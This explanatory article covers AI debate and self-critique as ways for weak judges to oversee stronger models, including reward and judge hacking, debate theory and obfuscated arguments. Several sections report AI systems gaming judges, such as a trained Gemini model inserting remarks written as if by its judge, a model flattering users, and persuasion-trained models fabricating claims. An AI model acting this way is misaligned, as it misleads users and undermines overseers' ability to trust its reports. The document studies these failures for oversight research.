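# Debate between AI models, and language models arguing against their own conclusions

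## Two ways of testing an answer that is hard to check

AI debate is a method for checking a language model's answer when the person who needs the answer could not have worked it out alone. Two models argue for opposing positions, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge can be a person or another model, and usually has less knowledge than the debaters. A simpler method uses only one model, which writes the strongest case it can against its own conclusion. This is commonly called steel-manning the counterargument.

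Both practices address scalable oversight, the problem, beginning in training, of how people or weaker models can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. It is easy to tell whether a model's poem rhymes, but hardly anyone can tell whether its summary of twenty research papers is right without reading the papers, and a person who reads them all has gained little from the summary.

### How feedback trains a model

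A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. OpenAI trains the model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning. Over many rounds, the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a rating, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

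Those ratings can come from people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected human rankings of model outputs and used them to train versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. People preferred the new models' outputs to the original's, even when the new model was a hundred times smaller. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer, or have a capable language model do the rating.

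*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater with limited time approves of it, and the score it gets from an automatic stand-in for that rater. Training raises this score, although developers want correct answers.

### Where convincing and correct come apart

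The distinction matters because raters miss some mistakes, and some of what they reward has little to do with quality. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of prose style in research papers, reviews the evidence. Raters prefer longer responses, so trained models write longer ones, and much of the measured gain from this kind of training comes from length. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text and agreement with the user's views.

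In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had begun to flatter users. It also validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model in training learns to score well by exploiting errors in the scoring, without doing the task better. When the errors are a judge's, they call it judge hacking. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic, using another model as a judge without an answer key. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model in training correctly worked out 5, 8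 and 28, but gave their total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, nearly five times the size of the model it was judging, accepted the answer.

Wang tested twelve pairings of model and judge. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. With one small judge, the share of correct answers fell from 33 per cent to 2 per cent, by which point the judge was accepting almost every answer. Weak models and short training explain some of the flat accuracy, but the larger of the two trained models improved by about five points when Wang rewarded correct answers directly.

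How wide can the gap get? Suppose a model is right one time in five, and its judge accepts all the right answers and nine in ten of the wrong ones. The judge then passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92 per cent of the answers, although 20 per cent are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the general relation, which in words is:

pass rate − accuracy = (share wrong × fraction of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × fraction of right answers rejected)

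The gap therefore can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had a model judge its own arithmetic and then trained it on those judgments. The pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. When the model was allowed to reason this way, the gap shrank to roughly ten points. Judge hacking can therefore widen the gap most when a model is often wrong, which is also when its users most need a check on its answers.

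When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, the fraction of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. But this protects a judge only as far as it can solve the problem itself, and the problems that motivate scalable oversight are ones it cannot solve.

The failure is not limited to small models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on hard mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the only judge. The reward rose while accuracy fell. Among other tricks, the model began inserting remarks written as if by the judge, and it did so in about 90 per cent of cases by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

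The evidence that training on human approval teaches models to mislead human judges is weaker than it is often taken to be. Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained on a stand-in for human approval, people with a few minutes per question accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading comprehension and 18 on programming. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll then examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the story that the questions were about, and the model being trained was given so little of it that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. In the one setting they re-ran, with full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the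 reward hacking disappeared. Wen and colleagues replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read long sources. Many real supervisors do lack that time, but this does not justify withholding most of the story from the model that had to answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but how strongly models act on that incentive under ordinary training remains an open question.

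### Debate, consultancy and steel-manning

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed debate, which gives a second model a reason to find the mistake. In the problem of the pictures, an opponent would point to the last line, and a judge who had skimmed the sum would then work it out. Often only one model has an answer to defend, and the other is a critic whose task is to find what is wrong with it. Rules differ on whether the critic must attack the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version in which the critic may also agree.

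Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The judge may question the consultant, but has to think of the questions. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reported that debates in his group's study with human debaters were 68 per cent as long as consultancies, because a judge with only one adviser must keep asking questions in case something important is missing.

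A lone advocate under pressure to persuade can also make things up, as well as omit them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, with nobody there to object, and rewarded them almost entirely for moving a juror, also a model, towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most people who use a chatbot are in the position of the judge in a consultancy, because one model has given an answer and they must decide whether to accept it.

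Word Spy defines a *steel man*, the opposite of a straw man, as the strongest version of an opponent's argument, particularly one that improves on the opponent's own version. The term now also covers the best objection to a position one holds oneself. In a self-challenge, a model writes objections to its own answer and then decides whether to revise the answer. The weakness is that the model can dismiss good objections, as people do. A writer at the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy jokes about the person who understands the strongest arguments against his position, finds that they are all bad, and concludes that this is why his position is correct.

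Multi-agent debate is a different procedure from the debate described here. Several models, often copies of the same model, read each other's answers and revise their own. The procedure usually ends in a vote, with no separate judge to persuade.

### Training, judging and improving an answer

People put opposing arguments to three uses, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

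Developers can use debate to train a model, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. They then test whether the model gives better answers than one trained without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. Their critic matters because it changes what earns a reward over thousands of examples, and the final user may never see a debate.

Debate can also help a judge evaluate an existing answer. This use doesn't change any model, and success is measured by how often the judge ends up right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after they read a debate between two copies of a strong model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People who dealt with a single consultant did not improve.

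Finally, an opposing argument can improve a single answer at the time it is given. The model drafts a reply to a question, then revises it in response to objections. This succeeds if the revised reply is better than the draft. A revision that only adds caveats may please the reader without being any closer to the truth. Self-challenge is used this way, and multi-agent debate usually is too.

The distinction matters when deciding whether to include rebuttals, because a result from one use may not hold for the other. Elasky and colleagues found that, once a critic had given its opening view, further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge. They left open whether rebuttals matter in training. Kenton and colleagues found that they can. With a deliberately weakened judge, adding a rebuttal kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and the trained model more accurate.

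### The four-day school week

The comparison from here on uses an invented example, in which a model reads twenty studies of schools that moved to a four-day week and concludes that the change does not lower test scores. An answer like this, which combines many sources into one conclusion, is a synthesis. The hidden flaw in this one is that seven of the studies use data from the same state, where the schools that switched were already improving.

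Seven studies of one state's data are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, so they support the conclusion less strongly than seven independent studies would. The data may also hide the harm in question. If the schools had been gaining two points a year and the short week reduced that gain by two points, scores would stay flat. A study that only compared scores before and after the switch would then find no loss. Neither problem is apparent from the synthesis, so a reader would have to open the seven papers, notice where their data came from and check how scores were changing before the switch.

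In a debate, one model defends the conclusion and another attacks it. The attacker wins if the judge rejects the conclusion, so it has a reason to search the studies for a specific flaw. If it finds the overlap, it can name the seven papers and the state, and the judge can check the claim without reading the other thirteen. The defender might answer that some of the seven had adjusted for the earlier improvement, and the judge can check that too. But the attacker might miss the overlap, or make up a different flaw that sounds equally convincing.

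In a self-challenge, the model that wrote the synthesis also writes the objections. It has read all twenty papers, so it could find the overlap, but it could instead object that many samples were small and that the long-term effects are unknown. Those objections apply to almost any body of research on schools, so they don't help distinguish a false conclusion from a true one. The same model then decides whether the objections are serious enough to change its answer, and it faces no penalty for choosing weak ones.

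The two kinds of objection can look equally thoughtful in writing. So what makes an opposing argument informative, and can a single model produce one against its own answer?

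## The debate game and the claim that truth has the advantage

A judge learns most from an objection when the objector had a strong incentive to look for a better one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI proposed creating that incentive by making the argument a game that only one model can win.

### The rules

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models see a question.
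2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains the other loses.

OpenAI suggests telling the judge to reward whichever model said "the most useful true thing". Unlike a school debater, neither model has to defend a false answer. Two models that agree can still compete by pointing out something the other missed. Usually one network plays both sides during training, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 without running the debate.

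OpenAI considered rewarding both models for honesty and rejected the idea. Nobody can define honesty precisely enough to reward it directly, and two models with a shared reward could agree on a consistent falsehood.

In the paper's example, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which the judge can check. The debate ends when a model resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor reason to stop, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

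The debate leaves out many things that matter to a holiday, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's mild summers. Each statement has to answer the one before it. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali still beats her original answer. A debater also needs to defeat only one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. OpenAI concedes that judges may find this unnatural, particularly when the unanswered argument is the more moving one.

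All the possible points and replies form a tree, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because both models chose where it went. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, someone who can't tell a good move in Go from a bad one can still watch a game and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

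### What a judge gains from an opponent

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, provides a way to measure how much the opponent adds. In this analysis, a fast program H that never makes mistakes replaces the human judge. H reads the question q and what the debaters have written, then outputs yes or no. It is fast in the sense that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

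H can answer the class of questions called P on its own, and the larger class NP if it is given a single proof to check. For a question q in NP, the answer is yes if there is a proof x for which H(q, x) = yes. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if it was slow to solve. A judge who reads one model's answer and its supporting case is also checking a single proof.

An opponent adds a second clause:

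there is a move x such that for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes

Suppose a traveller has a thousand possible destinations and can compare any two of them, but has no time to go through the list. Alice names a destination, Bob names a rival, and the traveller picks between the two. Say the traveller ranks Hawaii first, Bali second and Alaska third. If Alice opens with Alaska, Bob can win with Bali or Hawaii. If she opens with Bali, he can win with Hawaii. Only Hawaii beats every reply, so Alice has to open with it to be sure of winning, and the traveller finds the best of a thousand places with one comparison instead of 999. But if Alice opened with Alaska and a lazy Bob replied with somewhere worse, the traveller would go to Alaska.

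Longer debates extend the pattern to "there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move such that for every further reply", and so on, until H decides. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power, then perfectly played debate answers every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins from a given position in a length-limited game of Go. PSPACE contains all of NP and, complexity theorists believe, much more.

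The proposal's example of a long calculation is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. The rules make her split the total, so she says there are four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half, which really has two. Alice splits her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again points to the upper half. She has to claim one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge needs to know only that 15 is 3 times 5. With a million numbers, the same procedure takes about twenty splits, and the judge still tests only one number. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

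In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the step Bob points to, and the other three are the values needed to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that every problem debate can efficiently decide has a protocol in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

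These results are about ideal players. The original theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs, and OpenAI offered it only as an analogy. Still, it suggests that the judge's inability to solve the problem need not limit what debate can achieve. The limits would come from the judge's mistakes and from how well the debaters play.

### Digits from six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so OpenAI ran its first experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from six lit pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They couldn't lie about a pixel,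 but they could choose misleading ones. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely.

The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images. In a harder version with four pixels, the judge alone scored 48.2 per cent and the honest debater won 85.2 per cent of the time.

The honest debater's win rate depended heavily on a rule that the lying debater had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. When OpenAI dropped this rule and let the liar win with any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. These lower figures are more comparable to the results of the judge working alone, because in both cases the judge chose among ten digits, whereas under the rule it chose between only two. OpenAI partly offset the advantage of this narrower choice by letting the liar try all nine wrong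 digits on each image and counting the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them succeeded.

The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8. OpenAI thinks this is likely because debaters could reveal only lit pixels. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 is a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater couldn't reveal one.

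The debaters were search programs, not trained models, and they chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations and scoring them with the judge itself. So the experiment shows that honest play has an advantage over dishonest play when both sides search hard and know exactly how the judge will respond. It didn't test whether training would find such play, or whether the advantage remains when debaters can make false statements.

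### Four premises

The case for expecting true answers to win can be set out as an argument:

1. A lie is harder to defend in front of the judge than to refute.
2. If one debater's argument has a flaw, the other can find it and point to it.
3. The judge can correctly settle the claim on which the debate ends.
4. Both debaters play close to their best.

If all four hold, a false answer should lose, and a model rewarded for winning should learn to give true answers. OpenAI calls the claim about lies and refutations its central claim, and says that whether it holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

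#### Is refuting a lie easier than telling one?

Intuitively, truth has the advantage in debate because a lie has to fit with everything around it. OpenAI built a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The debaters can lie, and each can reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else. The honest player usually won, and OpenAI generally had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to think. However, these were only a few informal games, and a pixel could settle the facts in dispute.

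Some true claims, however, take longer to defend than to deny. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified debate in which each side may reveal a fixed number of true facts to a judge who reasons perfectly from them. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, the honest side wins because it can reveal them all. With one more relevant fact, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and each debater has nine turns. The honest debater can't finish the proof, and the opponent wins by talking about something else. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that sounds serious and takes several turns to explain away.

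Debaters in this model can only reveal facts, one at a time. If the honest debater could claim that all ten conditions hold and require the opponent to name one that fails, one turn would settle the debate. Kovařík and Carey think that broad claims like this, which commit the debater who makes them, are critical to the success of debate. The advantage of truth therefore depends partly on whether the rules force a liar to say something specific enough to be wrong.

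Conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence are harder to defend in a debate. Imagine that thirteen of the studies of the four-day school week each support the conclusion with a weight of 2, and three objections each count against it with a weight of 5. In total, the evidence favours the conclusion by 26 to 15. But if each side may make only three points, the judge hears 6 against 15 and rejects it. In Kovařík and Carey's version with independent evidence, the judge's error is exactly the difference between the weights of the evidence that the two sides left out.

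OpenAI's remedy is to let a debater state the total and the opponent challenge any part of it. This works perfectly when the considerations can be added up, but OpenAI was unsure whether it works otherwise. The seven school studies overlap, so they can't simply be added up. A debate about them would have to address how the evidence combines, which is harder to judge than any one study.

#### Can the opponent find the flaw?

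Matching the debaters is easy because the same network can play both. OpenAI suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A debater could then trivially discover an intentional lie by its opponent, but would still have to convince the judge.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle. In the original theorem, the honest debater may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question, which no real model could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the task. The protocols apply only to tasks where the model can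 write out reasoning that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. This excludes tasks that rely on expert intuition nobody can spell out.

Sometimes Bob has no single flaw to point to. If Alice simulates a hundred coin tosses and reports a hundred heads, each toss is plausible on its own. OpenAI saw that its halving procedure fails for simulations that involve chance, and left the problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later extended their protocols to human judgements that vary at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses a similar problem in ordinary arguments, where an error can be spread so widely that an opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't locate it.

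#### Can the judge settle the last point?

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need to rebut it with premises that both models accept but the judge doesn't. OpenAI suggests taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and finding out which questions people can't judge confidently. It doesn't claim that these measures would be enough, and it singles out moral questions as an area where success in debates about cats and dogs is little evidence that the method would work.

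Narrowing a dispute doesn't always leave a question the judge understands. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a debate over a proof thousands of pages long narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never met these terms might still see that the conclusion follows from three agreed statements. But a debater might also slip in a step that only looks logical. OpenAI expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and it should, because the judge is checking the form of an argument without being able to tell whether its content makes sense.

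OpenAI's fallback is to let a debater argue that the question can't be resolved, and to reward it if the argument succeeds. An undecided judge is much better off than one who has been misled into a confident wrong answer. But the rule needs balance, because a model that can always win by claiming a question can't be resolved is useless. Experiments are needed to show how real judges perform. Carro and colleagues found an improvement in people, which shows that at least some judges can benefit from debate on some questions.

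#### Do both sides play near their best?

No theorem guarantees that training two models against each other will produce good debaters. In one failure OpenAI says could happen, both models learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. A losing debater also has reason to take risks, such as making a misleading claim, just as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. If one debater is stronger, it may win even when its position is wrong.

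Some failures can be measured. OpenAI proposed asking judges for their opinion after each statement, since a debate in which every new statement reverses the verdict hasn't settled anything. Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of speakers. If that moves the judge's final estimate from 30 to 70 per cent, at least one of the two estimates is 20 points or more from the truth. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the judge is right, because in the case of the ten conditions the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

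The four premises also aren't independent. The judge in a short debate never sees most of the tree, and has to assume that anything left unsaid would not have changed the result. That assumption is more reliable when the opponent is able and eager to object. If Bob is weak or has no stake in the outcome, the judge learns almost nothing from his failure to object.

### Older theories of proof and advocacy

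Computer scientists studied weak judges and powerful, untrustworthy advisers for decades before anyone proposed debate for AI. In an interactive proof, a fast program questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may give false answers. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that one such prover is enough for the program to verify answers to every problem in PSPACE. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian later studied two competing provers.

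Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the results showing one prover is enough require a problem with an exact mathematical definition. Human judgement has no such definition, so a protocol can only put questions to a person and observe the answers. Once a calculation depends on a black box of this kind, Shamir's theorem no longer holds in general, but competition between provers makes efficient checking possible again. This is the best theoretical reason to prefer debate to a single adviser, at least for questions that depend on human judgement. These theories still idealise the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as a function that assigns a fixed yes or no to each question, which leaves no room for a judge who is tired or swayed by charm.

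Economists approached the subject through lobbying and the courts, where advisers have a stake in the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) ask when a decision-maker can rely on people who may withhold information but can't fake it. A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition between the parties. For example, if a car buyer assumes that any missing service record is bad, the seller of a good car has a reason to produce it. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can reduce or even eliminate the need for sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

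A zero-sum reward is designed to produce that opposition. The other conditions are harder to meet. Vaccari (2023) describes the result as applying when the parties are well informed and misreporting is too burdensome to be worthwhile. A language model can invent a study in a sentence, so the theory offers little support for debate among models without some way to verify quotations and data.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines the effort that goes into finding evidence. Its decision-maker can weigh evidence correctly, but depends on others to look for it and can reward them only according to the decision reached. If one investigator has to search for both sides and finds strong evidence for each, the evidence cancels out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing, so payment based on the decision can't reward his work. Two advocates who are each paid when their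 own side wins both have a reason to search. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension in which payment can also depend on the information provided, again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Partisans have a drawback as well, since they may withhold what they find. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) models a decision-maker choosing an adviser. Advisers whose opinions differ more from the decision-maker's work harder to find information but reveal less of it. The decision-maker still does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. In a debate, the opponent can expose what a partisan leaves out if the opponent knows about it.

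*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a debate in which the listener has time for only two arguments. Five facts bear on a decision, each favouring one side or the other, and the right decision is the side favoured by the majority. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie. The listener knows none of them and settles in advance which combinations of arguments will count as persuasive. Of the 32 possible combinations of facts, the best rule gets four wrong if one debater presents both arguments, and three wrong if the debaters speak in turn. If they speak simultaneously, the expected number of mistakes is five, which is worse than hearing only one side.

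An opponent therefore adds little here when it can only present its own fact alongside the first speaker's. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a procedure that makes no mistakes. The first debater names three facts he says are in his favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them is not. If most of the facts favour the first debater, he can name three that do. Otherwise he must include one that doesn't, and the listener has to check only that one. This procedure lets the first debater assert more than he proves and gives the second specific claims to refute. In the school example, the defender would claim that all twenty studies are independent, and the attacker would win by naming two that use the same state's data.

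## False arguments that nobody can pin down

A debater can expose a false claim by naming the part that is wrong, but only if it knows which part that is. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in late 2019, when it tested debate with people in place of models, and couldn't solve it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one.

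### Debates about physics

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

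Dishonest debaters avoided being pinned down in several ways. When one was asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, he pretended not to understand and asked his own question. Others kept repeating the most compelling part of their case. A dishonest debater who spoke persuasively could also frame the discussion so that a series of true statements led to a wrong answer.

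The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater had to break an argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to one of them, and the next round dealt only with that objection. Whoever won the last, narrowest round won the debate. These rules made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words.

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the side. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't, so nothing spills. If it includes the air, an increase in its displacement would make water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the step being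 challenged, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain the trick.

### Cross-examination

The team addressed ambiguity with cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement, so the copy's answers can't depend on which part of the argument is attacked later. With a language model, this only requires removing the later messages from its context. For people, the team proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

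In the iceberg debate, the honest side asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers no, the honest side attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers yes, the honest side attacks the claim that displacement rises. If different copies give different answers, the honest side shows the contradiction to the judge.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

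Cross-examination catches a debater whose story changes, but not one who tells a consistent story without knowing where it goes wrong. Barnes ran into this problem when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

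### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano called this problem "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are.

Producing one doesn't require much skill. Suppose the false conclusion is F, and A is some relevant claim that nobody in the debate can settle. The dishonest debater asserts two things:

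1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater supports a false claim F with two statements, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Since F is false, exactly one of these statements is wrong. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. The debater can then support each statement with a similar pair, which makes four claims, still with only one error. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and one of them is false. A judge who checks a hundred at random has about a one in ten chance of finding it.

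The honest debater can only reply that each step of the false argument has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can give the same reply to a long argument that is sound. Checking individual steps does little to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because nearly every step in the false one is also correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A computer can often tell that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A refinement of this check, the Miller–Rabin test, works quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody has published a comparably fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors, and the widely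 used RSA encryption system relies on factoring being hard.

Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the primality test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which one without finding a factor. He has to guess, and Alice divides the interval he chooses into ten smaller ones. After six rounds, the chance that he has picked the interval containing the factor every time is one in a million, and it takes about 300 rounds to get down to a single number. When Alice lied about the number of primes below 16, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half himself.

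Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest side could explain that factoring is notoriously hard, so Bob's failure to find the factor is no sign that there isn't one. They were more worried about their physics questions. They believed that for every question they had been studying, they could construct a false argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. They were a small team assessing their own arguments, which they hadn't systematically shown to other experts. Still, the difficulty is plausible, because a physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a suspicious way and yet be unable to justify that suspicion to a layperson.

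They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if checking steps at random would probably have exposed a flaw. That could be because the argument is short enough to search or it would take many errors to overturn it. Two later protocols develop these possibilities.

### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a researcher asks Alice to review whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher tells her to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what remains. Alice records every decision with the text that supports it. Where a decision is a matter of judgement, she predicts how many people would agree with it.

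Bob reads the record and either accepts it or objects to one step. Suppose Alice excluded a study and predicted that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects to that step, human raters judge only that study, not the rest of the review. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

If carrying out the instructions takes T steps, honest debaters need only slightly more than T steps. An obfuscated argument fails because the whole argument is written out and Bob can check every step. The debate needs only a fixed number of human judgements. When those judgements vary from person to person, the theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of debates, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this figure.

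The guarantee for variable judgements also requires that, if people's answers to individual questions shift slightly, the chance of reaching a particular final answer shifts by no more than K times as much. The fixed number of judgements needed grows with the square of K, and it can be large even when K is 1. Following the published protocol exactly would then take about twenty million judgements of the disputed step. That figure comes from the constants in a proof and isn't an estimate of what a practical system would need.

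The theorem also treats the typical human answer to each question as correct. It allows for raters who disagree at random but not for a mistake that most of them share, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open.

A bigger practical obstacle is the length of the record. A model may answer quickly using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text, and a version of its reasoning that a person could follow might be far longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the protocol, considers expanding only the step in dispute. Suppose the model reasons in 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to explain to a person. Explaining every step would take a million steps, but explaining only the one Bob picks brings the total to 2,000. However, Bob now has to pick from steps that neither side may be able to check, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

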